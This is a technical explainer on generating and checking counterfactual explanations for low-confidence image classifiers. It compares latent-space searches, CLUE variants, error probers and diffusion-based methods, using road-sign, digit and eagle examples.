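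Images like A exist because a picture has so many pixels. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 values. Suppose each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, affects the lead of the top class by 0.05 per unit. Shifting every value by one brightness level (1/255) in the direction that increases the lead would then add 2.4 to it. In the seven-class sign classifier, that would raise a lead of 3 to 5.4 and the top softmax probability from 0.77 to 0.97. PaRCE's familiarity factor gives only partial protection, because the autoencoder is also a neural network with thousands of inputs, and small coordinated changes can affect its reconstruction.

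Antorán and colleagues call such images "adversarial examples for uncertainty". One example is the noisy digit from their test of sensitivity analysis, which changed even pixels that are always black in the dataset. Pohland and Tomlin similarly found that the changes from IGD and FGD were sometimes hard to see or unrealistic, and generally did not remove the true cause of low competency.

IGD can still be useful for checking the competency score. If an invisible change raises the score from 0.14 to 0.92, the score is fragile around that image. Explanation requires limiting which images the search can produce. Newer methods for photographs do this with diffusion models, as in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), while Pohland and Tomlin's remaining methods do it with the autoencoder.

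### Decoding from the latent space

Write $g$ for the encoder and $h$ for the decoder. Autoencoder Reconstruction (Reco) has no loss and no search:

1. Encode the original image as $z = g(X)$.
2. Decode it again and use $X' = h(z)$ as the counterfactual.

The autoencoder tends to redraw strange images as ordinary ones. It often gives an overexposed sign a normal exposure, and it can remove an astronaut from an image of lunar ground. The procedure does not include a check of the score, so the operator has to compute $\hat\rho(X')$ afterwards.

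Latent Gradient Descent (LGD) starts from the same reconstruction and improves it. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L(z') = -\hat\rho\big(h(z')\big) + \gamma\, d(z, z')$$

where $d$ is again the negative cosine similarity by default.

1. Encode the original as $z = g(X)$ and set $z' = z$.
2. Decode $z'$, compute the score of the decoded image and add the distance term.
3. Take the gradient of the loss with respect to $z'$ and move $z'$ a small step against it.
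4. Stop once the score is above the threshold or the step limit is reached. Otherwise go back to step 2.
5. Decode the final $z'$ to get $X'$.

Latent Nearest Neighbors (LNN) replaces the search with a lookup in the held-out images that calibrated PaRCE.

1. Encode the original and every calibration image.
2. Find the calibration vector $z_{NN}$ closest to $z$. The default distance is the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute differences between the vectors' entries.
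3. Decode that vector and use $X' = h(z_{NN})$ as the counterfactual.

LNN doesn't use the competency score, so the nearest neighbour can itself be an image on which the classifier has low confidence. An operator could avoid this by removing low-scoring calibration images before the lookup. LNN could also show the retrieved photograph instead of its reconstruction. The photograph would be realistic, but its competency score might differ from the reconstruction's.

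### What the decoder prevents and what it changes

The size of the latent space limits what a search can add to an image. In the CLUE experiments on handwritten digits, the latent space had 20 dimensions and each image had 784 pixels. Most patterns of faint noise can't be described with 20 numbers, so the search can't add them. It can adjust features the numbers describe, such as the slant of a stroke or the shape of a loop.

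This protection is weaker far from the training images. Antorán and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training encourages the encoded images to fill the latent space smoothly. They still found sparsely filled gaps between the clusters of different digits, and points in those gaps decoded to poor images. The classifier was uncertain about these images, which helps steer a search for certainty away from them. Pohland and Tomlin describe their network only as an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the training images. Without the VAE's extra requirement, there is less reason to expect every point near an encoded image to decode well.

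Decoding also introduces unintended changes wherever the autoencoder reconstructs the original badly. For example, an overexposed sign with a small sticker on its rim might be decoded with normal exposure, no sticker and a smoother background. Comparing the two images doesn't show which of these changes raised the score.

Antorán and colleagues measured this effect by varying the size of the VAE. With a small VAE, merely encoding and decoding a digit removed much of the classifier's uncertainty about it. The resulting counterfactuals mostly highlighted features that the VAE couldn't reproduce, whether or not those features had made the classifier uncertain. Larger VAEs preserved more of the original uncertainty and changed the images less, and the classifier was just as confident on the final images. Training a VAE doesn't require labels, so a practitioner with few labelled images can often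 improve the VAE with unlabelled ones.

A more capable generator also has more ways to produce adversarial images. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that powerful generators can produce realistic images that are still adversarial, meaning that the classifier changes its answer without a matching change in what a person sees. A very powerful autoencoder may therefore bring back some of the adversarial changes that the latent space was meant to prevent, although one that is too weak makes irrelevant changes.

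Zaher and colleagues search for a class-change counterfactual along a whole path. They first connect the original to a real example of the target class, then adjust the path so that the images along it change smoothly. They measure this change with the internal features of a vision model that resists adversarial changes. They then let the far end of the path move, repeatedly pulling it towards the original while keeping it in the target class. I expect much of the protection against invisible changes to come from starting at a real example of the target class, since a perceptual distance alone gives them little weight. Zaher and colleagues also call this starting point critical. Something similar might work for competency, with the image retrieved by LNN at the far end of the path.

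Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Looking in the Mirror* that many methods rely on a separate encoder and generator and neglect the classifier's own feature space. Their method moves through that feature space and learns a mapping from features back to images. Their objection is weaker against LGD than against most latent searches, because PaRCE's autoencoder is part of the score that LGD explains. A sticker that the autoencoder can't reconstruct lowers the competency score, just as fine gravel would.

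One easy remedy is to show three images: the original, its plain reconstruction and the final counterfactual. Differences between the original and the reconstruction come from the autoencoder, and any further differences in the counterfactual come from the search. Computing the score for each image would show how much of the increase comes from each stage.

### CLUE, step by step

CLUE has a more fully documented search. In the notation used for LGD, with $H$ for the entropy of the Bayesian neural network's prediction and $x_0$ for the original image, it minimises

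$$\mathcal L(z) = H\big(h(z)\big) + \lambda_x \left\| h(z) - x_0 \right\|_1 + \lambda_y\, d_y$$

The middle term adds up the absolute pixel differences, which favours changing a few pixels over changing many. The last term, $d_y$, penalises changes in the predicted class probabilities. Antorán and colleagues set $\lambda_y$ to 0 in their main experiments, so the predicted class could change without penalty.

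1. Encode $x_0$ and use the mean of the encoder's output as the starting $z$.
2. Decode $z$ and compute the entropy of the classifier's prediction for the decoded image.
3. Add the weighted pixel distance to get the loss.
4. Take the gradient through the classifier and the decoder, and update $z$ with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate. The learning rate is 0.1.
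5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 3 and at most 35 times. Stop early if the loss falls by less than 1% of its starting value three times in a row.
6. Decode the final $z$.

The starting point matters most for images. When Antorán and colleagues started from $z = 0$ instead of the encoder's output, they needed larger pixel changes to reduce uncertainty about the digits by a similar amount. On three of their four tabular datasets, the two starting points gave indistinguishable results.

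They chose $\lambda_x$ separately for each dataset so that the entropy and distance terms were similar in size. For the digits, it was 25 divided by the number of pixels (784), or about 0.032. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one black pixel white adds about 0.032 to the loss. Lowering the entropy by 0.5, the rejection threshold, therefore offsets about 16 such changes beyond the reconstruction error.

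To display the result, Antorán and colleagues square each pixel's change and keep its sign. A change of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01, while a change of 0.9 shrinks only to 0.81, so faint reconstruction noise almost disappears.

CLUE and LGD share their basic design but differ in most of the details:

| | CLUE | Latent Gradient Descent |
|---|---|---|
| What the search improves | Entropy of a Bayesian neural network | PaRCE score |
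| Distance to the original | Sum of absolute pixel differences | Negative cosine similarity of latent vectors |
| Optional penalty on changing the prediction | Yes | No |
| Image generator | Separate VAE | The autoencoder inside PaRCE |
| Starting point | Encoder's output | Encoder's output |
| Stopping rule | Loss stops improving, or 35 steps | Score passes the threshold, or a step limit |

The difference in how the two methods measure distance has the largest effect on what the images show. CLUE compares the decoded image with the original, so its loss includes the VAE's reconstruction errors, and minimizing it pushes the search to correct them where it can. LGD compares only latent vectors, so its distance is already at its minimum when the search starts. If the reconstruction has lost the sticker, the glare and half the background, no value of $\gamma$ will make the search restore them.

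LGD is also partly circular. The autoencoder can usually rebuild an image that its own decoder has just produced, so the image's familiarity factor will tend to be high whatever it depicts. Reco alone passed the threshold for most of Pohland and Tomlin's images, leaving LGD little or nothing to do. For the other images, LGD probably works mainly on the softmax factor.

Because of its stopping rule, LGD usually returns an image just above the confidence threshold, perhaps with a score of 0.81 when the threshold is 0.8. CLUE continues while the loss improves, so its final image can have an entropy far below the threshold, or still above it if lowering the entropy further would add too much pixel distance.

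*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) drops the distance term altogether. Its update is

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z f\big(h(z)\big)$$

where $f$ is the model output to be raised and $\eta$ is the step size. The counterfactual stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops as soon as the output reaches its target. This is a useful baseline for LGD, since anyone who sets $\gamma$ to 0 gets the same procedure with the competency score as $f$.

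### Finding several explanations

A single counterfactual shows one way to remove the model's uncertainty, so Antorán and colleagues looked for others by adding random noise to the starting vector and running CLUE again. These runs often led to different digits, but in a few cases the search found no image on which the model was much more certain than on the original.

Noise gives little control over where the searches go. In 20 dimensions, random noise of a fixed size puts nearly all the starting points at about the same distance from the original, and the searches can still move far from it. *δ-CLUE* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) therefore confines the search to a ball of radius $\delta$ around the encoded original $z_0$.

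1. Choose a starting point inside the ball, for example in a random direction and at a random distance up to $\delta$.
2. Take a gradient step on the CLUE loss.
3. If the new point is outside the ball, move it back to the surface with
$$z \leftarrow z_0 + \delta\, \frac{z - z_0}{\|z - z_0\|_2}$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling, then decode the result. Keep it only if its entropy is below the threshold.
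5. Start again from another point until there are enough explanations.

(The published algorithm omits the leading $z_0$ in the third step. Without it, the formula would move the point onto a ball around the origin.)

The radius now largely replaces the distance penalty, and Ley and colleagues dropped the penalty in some experiments ($\lambda_x = 0$). They took the eight most uncertain digits in the test set and tried radii from 0.5 to 3.5. Small balls typically contained counterfactuals from only one class. Larger balls gave more classes and lower entropy, but the counterfactuals changed the image more. For one ambiguous digit, reaching a given level of certainty took a smaller change for a 2 than for a 4 or a 9, so the set of counterfactuals also shows which classes are closest to the original image.

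Many of the searches end in the same place. A set of 100 searches with 30 steps each needs 3,000 evaluations of the classifier, and with 300 sampled networks per evaluation that comes to 900,000 network passes for one image. To reduce the waste, Ley and colleagues developed ∇-CLUE, which searches for $k$ counterfactuals at once and rewards them for being different:

$$\mathcal L(z_1, \dots, z_k) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal L(z_i) - \lambda_D\, D(z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

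The main choice for $D$ is the determinant of a matrix with entries $1/(1 + d(z_i, z_j))$. For two counterfactuals at distance $d$, this equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 when they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.96 at a distance of 4. Separating two near-duplicates therefore raises $D$ much more than pushing distant counterfactuals further apart. With $k = 10$, the method needed fewer counterfactuals than δ-CLUE for the same diversity, but the average uncertainty of the counterfactuals rose slightly.

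### Learning one change for a whole group

GLAM-CLUE (global amortised CLUE) avoids running a search for every image. Ley and colleagues assume that images in the same group are uncertain for similar reasons, so a single shift $\theta$ in latent space can correct them all. For handwritten 4s, training works as follows:

1. Divide the training images of 4s into those on which the classifier is uncertain and those on which it is certain.
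2. Encode the uncertain ones.
3. Start with $\theta$ as the difference between the two groups' average latent vectors.
4. Adjust $\theta$ by gradient descent to minimise
$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \lambda_\theta \|\theta\|_1 + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x \in \text{certain}} \left\| h(z_i + \theta) - x \right\|_2^2$$
5. Stop when the loss has converged, and store $\theta$.

The sum measures how far each of the $n$ uncertain images, once shifted and decoded, is from the nearest certain image. The other term keeps the shift small. Explaining a new uncertain 4 then requires encoding it, adding $\theta$ and decoding the result. This was about 200 times faster per image than CLUE, not counting the training.

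The classifier's uncertainty is used only to sort images into certain and uncertain groups, and isn't part of the training loss. Using CLUE's counterfactuals as the certain images gave better results, but this requires running CLUE on the training set first. When Ley and colleagues applied the learned shift to uncertain 4s, the classifier still labelled 98% of the results as 4s, compared with 87% for CLUE, which has no term that favours a particular class.

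GLAM-CLUE requires knowing which group an image belongs to, which is a problem when the classifier is unsure of the class. The operator can try the shift for each plausible class and keep the best result. A single shift also fails when members of a group need opposite corrections. In a preliminary trial on a dataset of symbols with black or white backgrounds, shifts computed from group averages gave almost incoherent images, apparently because the two kinds of background cancelled out. The same would probably happen with a group that contained both overexposed and underexposed 30 km/h signs. Grouping the signs by defect as well as class would help, but the operator would then need to know the defect that the counterfactual is supposed to reveal.

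### Choosing a method and its settings

Pohland and Tomlin suggest IGD or FGD when closeness to the original matters most. I think closeness is rarely the right priority for explaining low competency, because a person can't see what changed in an almost identical image. A decoded image is usually better, as long as the autoencoder reproduces ordinary images well enough for the important difference to stand out.

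When speed matters, Reco and LNN are good options because neither runs an iterative search. It also makes sense to try Reco first and run LGD only if the reconstruction scores below the threshold. GLAM-CLUE suits large collections of images with a few recurring problems.

PaRCE's two factors, which distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, can also help decide how many counterfactuals to generate. A set of counterfactuals will show the competing interpretations of an ambiguous image, while one corrected version may be enough for an image that glare has made unfamiliar.

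Pohland and Tomlin give no values for $\gamma$, the step size or the step limit, and they identify the choice of these parameters and the stopping rule as the most immediate things to improve. Antorán and colleagues' rule of giving the two terms similar sizes is a reasonable starting point, but the effect of $\gamma$ also depends on when the search stops. Suppose that moving a distance $t$ in latent space raises the score to $0.4 + 0.5t$ and adds a penalty of $\gamma t^2$. The loss is lowest at $t = 0.25/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the search settles at $t = 0.5$ and a score of 0.65, so it won't reach a threshold of 0.8 however many steps it takes. With any $\gamma$ below about 0.31, it reaches the threshold and stops at $t = 0.8$. A real latent space has many directions, so $\gamma$ also influences which route the search takes. Still, it is sensible to start with a large $\gamma$ and reduce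 it until the search succeeds.

A search can also fail because of its step size. *ACAT* (2023) examined an earlier method that takes a single step along the latent gradient, with the step size chosen separately for each image. The aim was to turn brain scans with a lesion into scans that a classifier would label healthy. In several cases, no step size lowered the probability of a lesion enough, and the results could differ a lot from the original scan. Taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one is safer.

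The gradient is sometimes too small to follow, for example when PaRCE's familiarity factor is close to zero. Starting from the reconstruction often avoids this, because the reconstruction is more familiar. Minimising $-\ln\hat\rho$ instead of $-\hat\rho$ may also help, because the logarithm still has a clear slope when the score is one in a billion. If the search stalls for other reasons, a few restarts from nearby points are worth trying.

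If all of this fails, the operator can use LNN, with low-scoring calibration images removed, and label the result as a similar familiar image rather than a minimal correction. It may be better to show nothing. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* would reject the counterfactual for any image whose model uncertainty is above a chosen limit. Applied strictly, that rule would also discard useful cases, such as a lunar image in which the only difference is a missing astronaut. When a search fails, however, its last candidate is still an image on which the model is unsure, so the system should report that it found no high-competency counterfactual rather than present that candidate as one.

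## Checking that the confident answer is also correct

A high competency score doesn't mean the classifier's answer is right. Pohland and Tomlin judged their counterfactuals by seven measures, including the score, closeness to the original, realism and speed, but they didn't report how often the classifier labelled the new images correctly. They could easily have checked this for the five whole-picture defects, because they made the defective images from ordinary test images with known labels.

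PaRCE's score can't replace this check, because its calibration uses ordinary held-out images, while a counterfactual usually comes from a search for high scores. Such a search finds images that the classifier handles well, but also images whose scores are too high. A score of 0.9 on a counterfactual therefore doesn't imply a 90% chance that the answer is right. Deployed systems also tend to accept confident predictions automatically, as Shin and Kim point out, so a confident error can pass without anyone looking at it.

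### Three outcomes

Suppose the classifier labels the unseen 20 km/h sign as a 30, with a low score. The counterfactual shows a clean 30 km/h sign, which the classifier labels 30 with a high score. That label is correct for the new image, but the label for the original photograph is still wrong, and a car that followed it would drive 10 km/h too fast.

A confident counterfactual can turn out in three ways (the examples are invented):

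| Outcome | Original | Counterfactual | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, now recognised | Overexposed 80 sign | Clear 80 sign | 80 |
| Content changed to a familiar class | 20 sign | Clear 30 sign | 30 |
| Confident and wrong | Overexposed 80 sign | Slightly smudged 80 sign | 30 |

The first outcome is impossible for the 20 km/h sign because that sign is missing from the classifier's list of classes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) calls this a new-class shift and distinguishes it from shifts that preserve the label, such as a change of lighting. After a new-class shift, the classifier can only be right about an image whose content has changed. Latent Gradient Descent reached the threshold on all 600 of Pohland and Tomlin's low-competency sign images, but 100 of those were 20 km/h signs, so at least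 a sixth of its successes were not repairs.

A counterfactual meant to explain a label should change the image's content. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* calls a counterfactual for "smiling" true if the person in the new picture really smiles. A changed digit can also help explain low competency, as long as nobody applies the new label to the original image.

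Comparing the classifier's two answers doesn't distinguish these outcomes. In the 20 km/h example, the classifier answers 30 both before and after, although the content has changed. If it misreads a handwritten 4 as a 9 and then correctly reads a cleaner version, its answer changes although both images show the same 4.

### Training a network to predict errors

Joung, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Probing Network Decisions*, built a target for the search from the classifier's actual successes and failures. They train a small second network, the prober, to predict whether the classifier is right (a hit) or wrong (a miss):

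1. Train the classifier and run it on labelled images.
2. For each image, store the feature vector that the classifier passes to its final layer. This has 256 numbers in three of their classifiers and 2,048 in the fourth.
3. Mark the vector as a hit if the classifier's answer matches the true label, and as a miss otherwise.
4. Train the prober, which has three fully connected layers, to predict the mark from the vector.

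The true labels are necessary only for training. Afterwards, the prober can flag an image that nobody has labelled.

Good classifiers make few mistakes, so the prober sees few misses. In its MNIST training data, hits outnumber misses by about 71 to 1, and a prober that always answered "hit" would be right almost every time. Joung and colleagues make two adjustments. They count misses twice as heavily, and they use label smoothing, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1 to discourage extreme confidence. If $p$ is the prober's probability of a hit and $q$ is the smoothed target, the loss for one image is

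$$\mathcal L = -\big[\, q \ln p + 2\,(1-q) \ln (1-p) \,\big]$$

(This form follows the paper's description rather than its published formula, which sums over both labels and so would make the weight scale hits and misses alike.) With 71 hits for every miss, a weight of 2 raises the misses' share of the training signal only from roughly 1.4% to 2.7%.

They tested the prober on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs from ten easily distinguished classes (ImageNette). The last column below is calculated from the ratio of hits to misses.

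| Dataset | Hits per miss in test | AUROC | Misses accepted when 95% of hits are | Prober's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "hit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51.3 | 0.98 | 4% | 98.6% | 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13.0 | 0.86 | 45% | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 0.84 | 69% | 84.1% | 78.9% |
| ImageNette | 6.5 | 0.84 | 60% | 84.6% | 86.7% |

The prober ranks hits above misses fairly well on all four datasets and very well on MNIST. It is a much weaker filter on the other three, where a threshold that accepts 95% of the hits also accepts 45% to 69% of the misses. On Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette, it is less accurate than always answering "hit".

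Joung and colleagues also found that, on all four datasets, the images the prober marked as misses had lower top softmax probabilities and higher entropy than the ones it marked as hits. The softmax output may therefore already show much of what the prober detects. They report no softmax baseline, so it isn't clear how much the training on errors adds.

### Searching for a predicted hit

The counterfactual comes from a gradient search in latent space, with the prober's raw "hit" score $s_{\text{hit}}$ as the target. The generator is RealNVP, a type of normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network, so each image has exactly one latent vector and decoding that vector returns exactly the same image. With $g$ for the map from images to latent vectors, $h$ for its inverse and $v$ for the classifier's feature vector, the procedure is:

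1. Compute $z = g(X)$ for an image that the prober marks as a miss.
2. Decode $z$, pass the image through the classifier and give the resulting feature vector to the prober.
3. Move $z$ a small step in the direction that raises the hit score:
$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, \nabla_z\, s_{\text{hit}}\big(v(h(z))\big)$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then decode the final $z$ to get the counterfactual.

No true label and no target class appear anywhere in the search.

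The generator method comes from *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022). Unlike an autoencoder, it starts the search from an exact copy of the original image. A sticker on a sign would survive encoding, so any difference in the final image must come from the search. The method needs more memory, though, because every layer of the flow needs as many values as the image has.

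A flow can represent any image, including an adversarial one, so invertibility alone doesn't keep the search realistic. The protection comes from how the flow stretches space. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$, a small latent step changes the image by approximately

$$\eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla_X\, s_{\text{hit}}$$

while a pixel search would change it by $\eta\, \nabla_X s_{\text{hit}}$. In a well-trained flow, $JJ^{\top}$ is large in the few directions in which real images vary and small in the others, so it suppresses most patterns of faint noise. Dombrowski and colleagues tested this by turning handwritten fours into nines. The pixel search produced images closer to the originals in pixel distance (2.5 on average, against 4.8 for the latent search) but further away in latent distance (41.9 against 35.3).

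A realistic edit can change which digit an image shows. In one example, a latent search kept the stroke width and slant of a 4 but closed the gap at the top, making a convincing 9. That search was meant to produce a 9, but a search for confidence could make the same edit to an ambiguous 4.

### What the repair test shows

Joung and colleagues tested the counterfactuals only on MNIST, where the prober worked best. For each test image that the prober had marked as a miss, they generated a counterfactual and ran the classifier on it. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the true label of the original image.

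Among all the flagged images, accuracy rose from 25% to 90%. For true misses, which the classifier had really got wrong, it rose from 0% to 86.67%. For false misses, which the classifier had labelled correctly despite the prober's warning, it stayed at 100%. (One passage in the paper swaps these two definitions, but the captions and numbers fit the ones given here.)

These percentages would fit a sample of only 20 flagged images. An initial accuracy of 25% would then mean 15 true misses and 5 false misses. Repairing 13 of the 15 true misses gives the 86.67% repair rate and a final accuracy of 18 out of 20, or 90%. Larger multiples of 20 would give the same figures, but the detection results also suggest small numbers, since the exact share of misses accepted on MNIST is 3.57%, or one in 28. If there were 15 true misses, a 95% confidence interval for the repair rate runs from about 62% to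 96%.

The top softmax probability reportedly rose by an average of 29.21 percentage points for all flagged images, 29.21 for true misses and 33.40 for false misses. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the overall average has to lie strictly between the averages of the two groups.

Even with a small sample, 13 repairs out of 15 is a striking result for a search that doesn't use labels. A search that only raised the top softmax probability might often strengthen the wrong answer, because that answer starts with the highest probability. Running this simpler search on the same images would show whether the prober has learned something about the errors. It would also help to have people label the two or more images that weren't repaired, because accuracy against the original label can't show whether the classifier misread them or the search drew a clean example of the wrong digit.

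### The prober compared with a competency score

The prober learns from labelled errors, while PaRCE's training and calibration use no individual errors. The prober should therefore be better at detecting familiar kinds of mistake, which PaRCE detects relatively poorly.

The two outputs also mean different things. The weighting and smoothing distort the prober's probability. For images on which the classifier is right with probability $r$, the average target is $\bar q = 0.1 + 0.8r$, and the output that minimises the loss is

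$$p = \frac{\bar q}{\bar q + 2(1 - \bar q)}$$

An ideal prober outputs only 0.82 for an image that the classifier is certain to get right, and its output falls below one half whenever $r$ is below about 0.71. At a threshold of 0.8, it would accept only images on which the classifier has at least a 98.6% chance of being right. At 0.9, it would reject every image.

The difference is biggest for inputs unlike any error in the training data. If the 20 km/h sign produces a feature vector close to those of ordinary 30 km/h signs, the prober was trained mostly on hits in that region and will probably predict another. The system would then generate no counterfactual. If the vector falls far from all the training vectors, the prober's output is a guess. Joung and colleagues didn't test unseen classes.

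Jaeger and colleagues tested a similar method, ConfidNet, which learns to predict the probability of the true class. They measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all possible thresholds. On wildlife photographs from the same distribution as the training set, ConfidNet's error rate was 14.3%, compared with 6.2% for plain softmax. On a medical dataset, ConfidNet did better, with 0.5% against 1.0%. But neither ConfidNet nor any other method in the benchmark consistently beat softmax across the full range of datasets and shifts.

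PaRCE's familiarity factor helps little with the 20 km/h signs, and its scores don't indicate whether the right answer is one of the classifier's classes. Pohland and Tomlin report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of only 0.07 between the scores of misread familiar signs and those of 20 km/h signs. (As with the lunar images, the AUROC listed for this comparison is inconsistent with the distance.) A search could require both a predicted hit and a low reconstruction loss, but a clean 30 km/h sign would pass both tests.

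### A short checking procedure

Whichever target the search uses, someone still has to compare the content of the two images. For a sample of counterfactuals, an operator can do the following:

1. Record the classifier's answer for the original and for the counterfactual.
2. Have a person label the original, and only then the counterfactual, without seeing the classifier's answers. The options should include "none of these classes" and "can't tell".
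3. Run a separately trained second classifier on both images.
4. Sort the cases by the person's labels, and look again at any case where the second classifier disagrees.

The order in step 2 matters because someone who has just seen a clean 30 is more likely to see a 30 in the blurred original.

| Person's labels for the two images | Classifier's answer for the counterfactual | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
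| Same | Matches | Same content, now recognised |
| Different | Matches the label of the new image | Content changed |
| Same or different | Doesn't match the label of the new image | Confident and wrong |
| "Can't tell" for the original | Matches the label of the new image | One possible reading of the original |

In the last case, it is worth running several searches and counting how many results fall in each class, as Ley and colleagues do to measure diversity. If ten searches all produced a confident 3, that would be weaker evidence for a 3 than it seems, because every search could make the same change to the content.

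The second classifier is useful because adversarial changes often work on only one model. Dombrowski and colleagues trained a simpler classifier with 92% accuracy on handwritten digits, and it classified the flow's counterfactuals as the target digit much more often than images from a pixel search. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021), Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent turned this check into an "oracle score", the share of counterfactuals on which the two classifiers agree. On MNIST, the score was 93% for a method based on a generative model and 73% for a pixel search. When they trained new models on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 instead of −0.5 to 0.5, the scores for the same counterfactuals were 92% and 48%. The result for an adversarial-looking image can therefore depend heavily on the second classifier.

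Using several classifiers reduces this dependence. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses a committee of classifiers as a cheap but imperfect substitute for human judgement. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) scored every counterfactual with six independently trained classifiers of varying quality, and the ranking of the generation methods hardly changed from one classifier to another. This is good evidence that classifier scores can be used to compare methods, but it doesn't show whether any single image is correct.

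A committee of classifiers can't replace the person when all its members share the original classifier's list of classes. If that list has seven speed limits and 20 km/h isn't one of them, every member has to mislabel a 20 km/h sign, and they may all label it 30 km/h. A second classifier trained on a longer list that includes 20 km/h would catch this error, but not an error on a sign that is missing from both lists.

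The sample also has to be large enough. If a person checks 20 counterfactuals and finds no changed content, the true rate of changed content could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 100 clean cases, the limit falls to about 3%. Operators should count new-class images separately, because a sample of mostly overexposed signs gives little evidence about what the search does to a sign that reads 20.

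## Explaining an error when the true label is known

If a classifier mislabels a photograph of a bald eagle and a person later records the correct label, a developer may want to know what in the photograph led to the mistake. The prober from the previous section suits unlabelled images. When the true label is known, the search can use the usual class-change objective, with the true class as the target.

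The original shows an eagle, so a good result shows the same scene with an eagle that the classifier labels correctly. The differences between the two images suggest what the original lacked or what misled the classifier, and the developer can test this on new photographs.

Pohland and Tomlin's autoencoders only had to reproduce images of the lunar surface and road signs. Photographs of more varied subjects, such as eagles and spoons, need a stronger generator, and much of the work since 2022 has used diffusion models.

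### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Its training examples are clean images $x_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; \epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero and the picture disappears into the noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image. If $\hat\epsilon$ is its prediction, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

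$$\hat x_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \Big( x_t - \hat\epsilon\, \sqrt{1-\alpha_t} \Big)$$

To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise. A latent diffusion model does this in an autoencoder's compressed latent space, which takes less computation.

To edit a photograph, one adds only a moderate amount of noise and then denoises. The layout mostly survives, while the details are open to change. A classifier can steer those changes, because by Bayes' rule the direction towards images of class $y$ has two parts:

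$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

The denoising network supplies the first part, which points towards more natural images. The classifier supplies the second, usually multiplied by a weight. A counterfactual also needs a third part, the gradient of a distance to the original photograph, which keeps the image close to that photograph.

The main difficulty is that ordinary classifiers are trained on clean images, so their gradients on noisy images are unreliable and can lead to adversarial changes. Most methods therefore estimate the clean image at each step and give that estimate to the classifier.

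### Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations

The method in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, LDCE for short, can use a public text-to-image model, so it doesn't need the classifier's training data. For a misclassified bald eagle it works as follows:

1. Encode the photograph and add noise up to a chosen step.
2. Predict the noise twice, once without a prompt and once with the prompt "a photo of a bald eagle".
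3. Use the unprompted prediction to estimate the clean image, decode it and run the classifier on it.
4. Compute two gradients with respect to the noisy latent image, one for the classifier's loss on "bald eagle" and one for the sum of absolute pixel differences from the original.
5. At each latent position, compare the classifier's gradient with the difference between the two noise predictions. Set the gradient to zero wherever the angle between them is above a limit, which is 50° for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.
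6. Rescale both gradients to unit length, weight them, and use them to adjust the noise prediction. Take one denoising step.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until no noise remains, then decode the result.

The weights on ImageNet are 3.95 for the classifier and 1.2 for the distance, so the pull towards the true class is up to about three times as strong as the pull back to the original image.

Step 5, the filter, is the method's main addition. The difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions shows how the diffusion model would make the picture more like an eagle, and the filter keeps only the parts of the classifier's gradient that roughly agree with that difference. The filter lowers the success rate. On ImageNet, 98.4% of counterfactuals reached their target class without it, compared with 84.4% for the text-prompted version that uses it. A second version, which uses a diffusion model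 trained on ImageNet's classes, reached the target in 83.1% of cases but produced clearly more realistic images.

The filter could also hide some causes of error. Suppose a classifier recognises eagles partly by a photographer's watermark. The diffusion model is unlikely to associate the watermark with eagles, so step 5 would tend to remove that part of the gradient. An earlier method, DVCE, had a more serious version of this problem. It steadied the gradients with a second classifier trained to resist adversarial changes, and the two classifiers' gradients differed by more than 60° in about 98% of comparisons. The second classifier then largely determined the picture, although it wasn't the model being explained.

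The LDCE experiments also included a plain gradient search in the latent space of the diffusion model's autoencoder, without denoising. This search produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Pohland and Tomlin's Latent Gradient Descent is a search of this kind, so replacing its small autoencoder with a high-quality one would probably not be enough to make it work on photographs.

### From three counterfactuals to a repair

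Researchers at the University of Freiburg applied LDCE to errors made by ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They steered each misclassified photograph to its true class and looked at what had changed. One pair of images suggested that the network fails to recognize young bald eagles because their heads and tails haven't turned white yet. Two other pairs suggested that it mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes.

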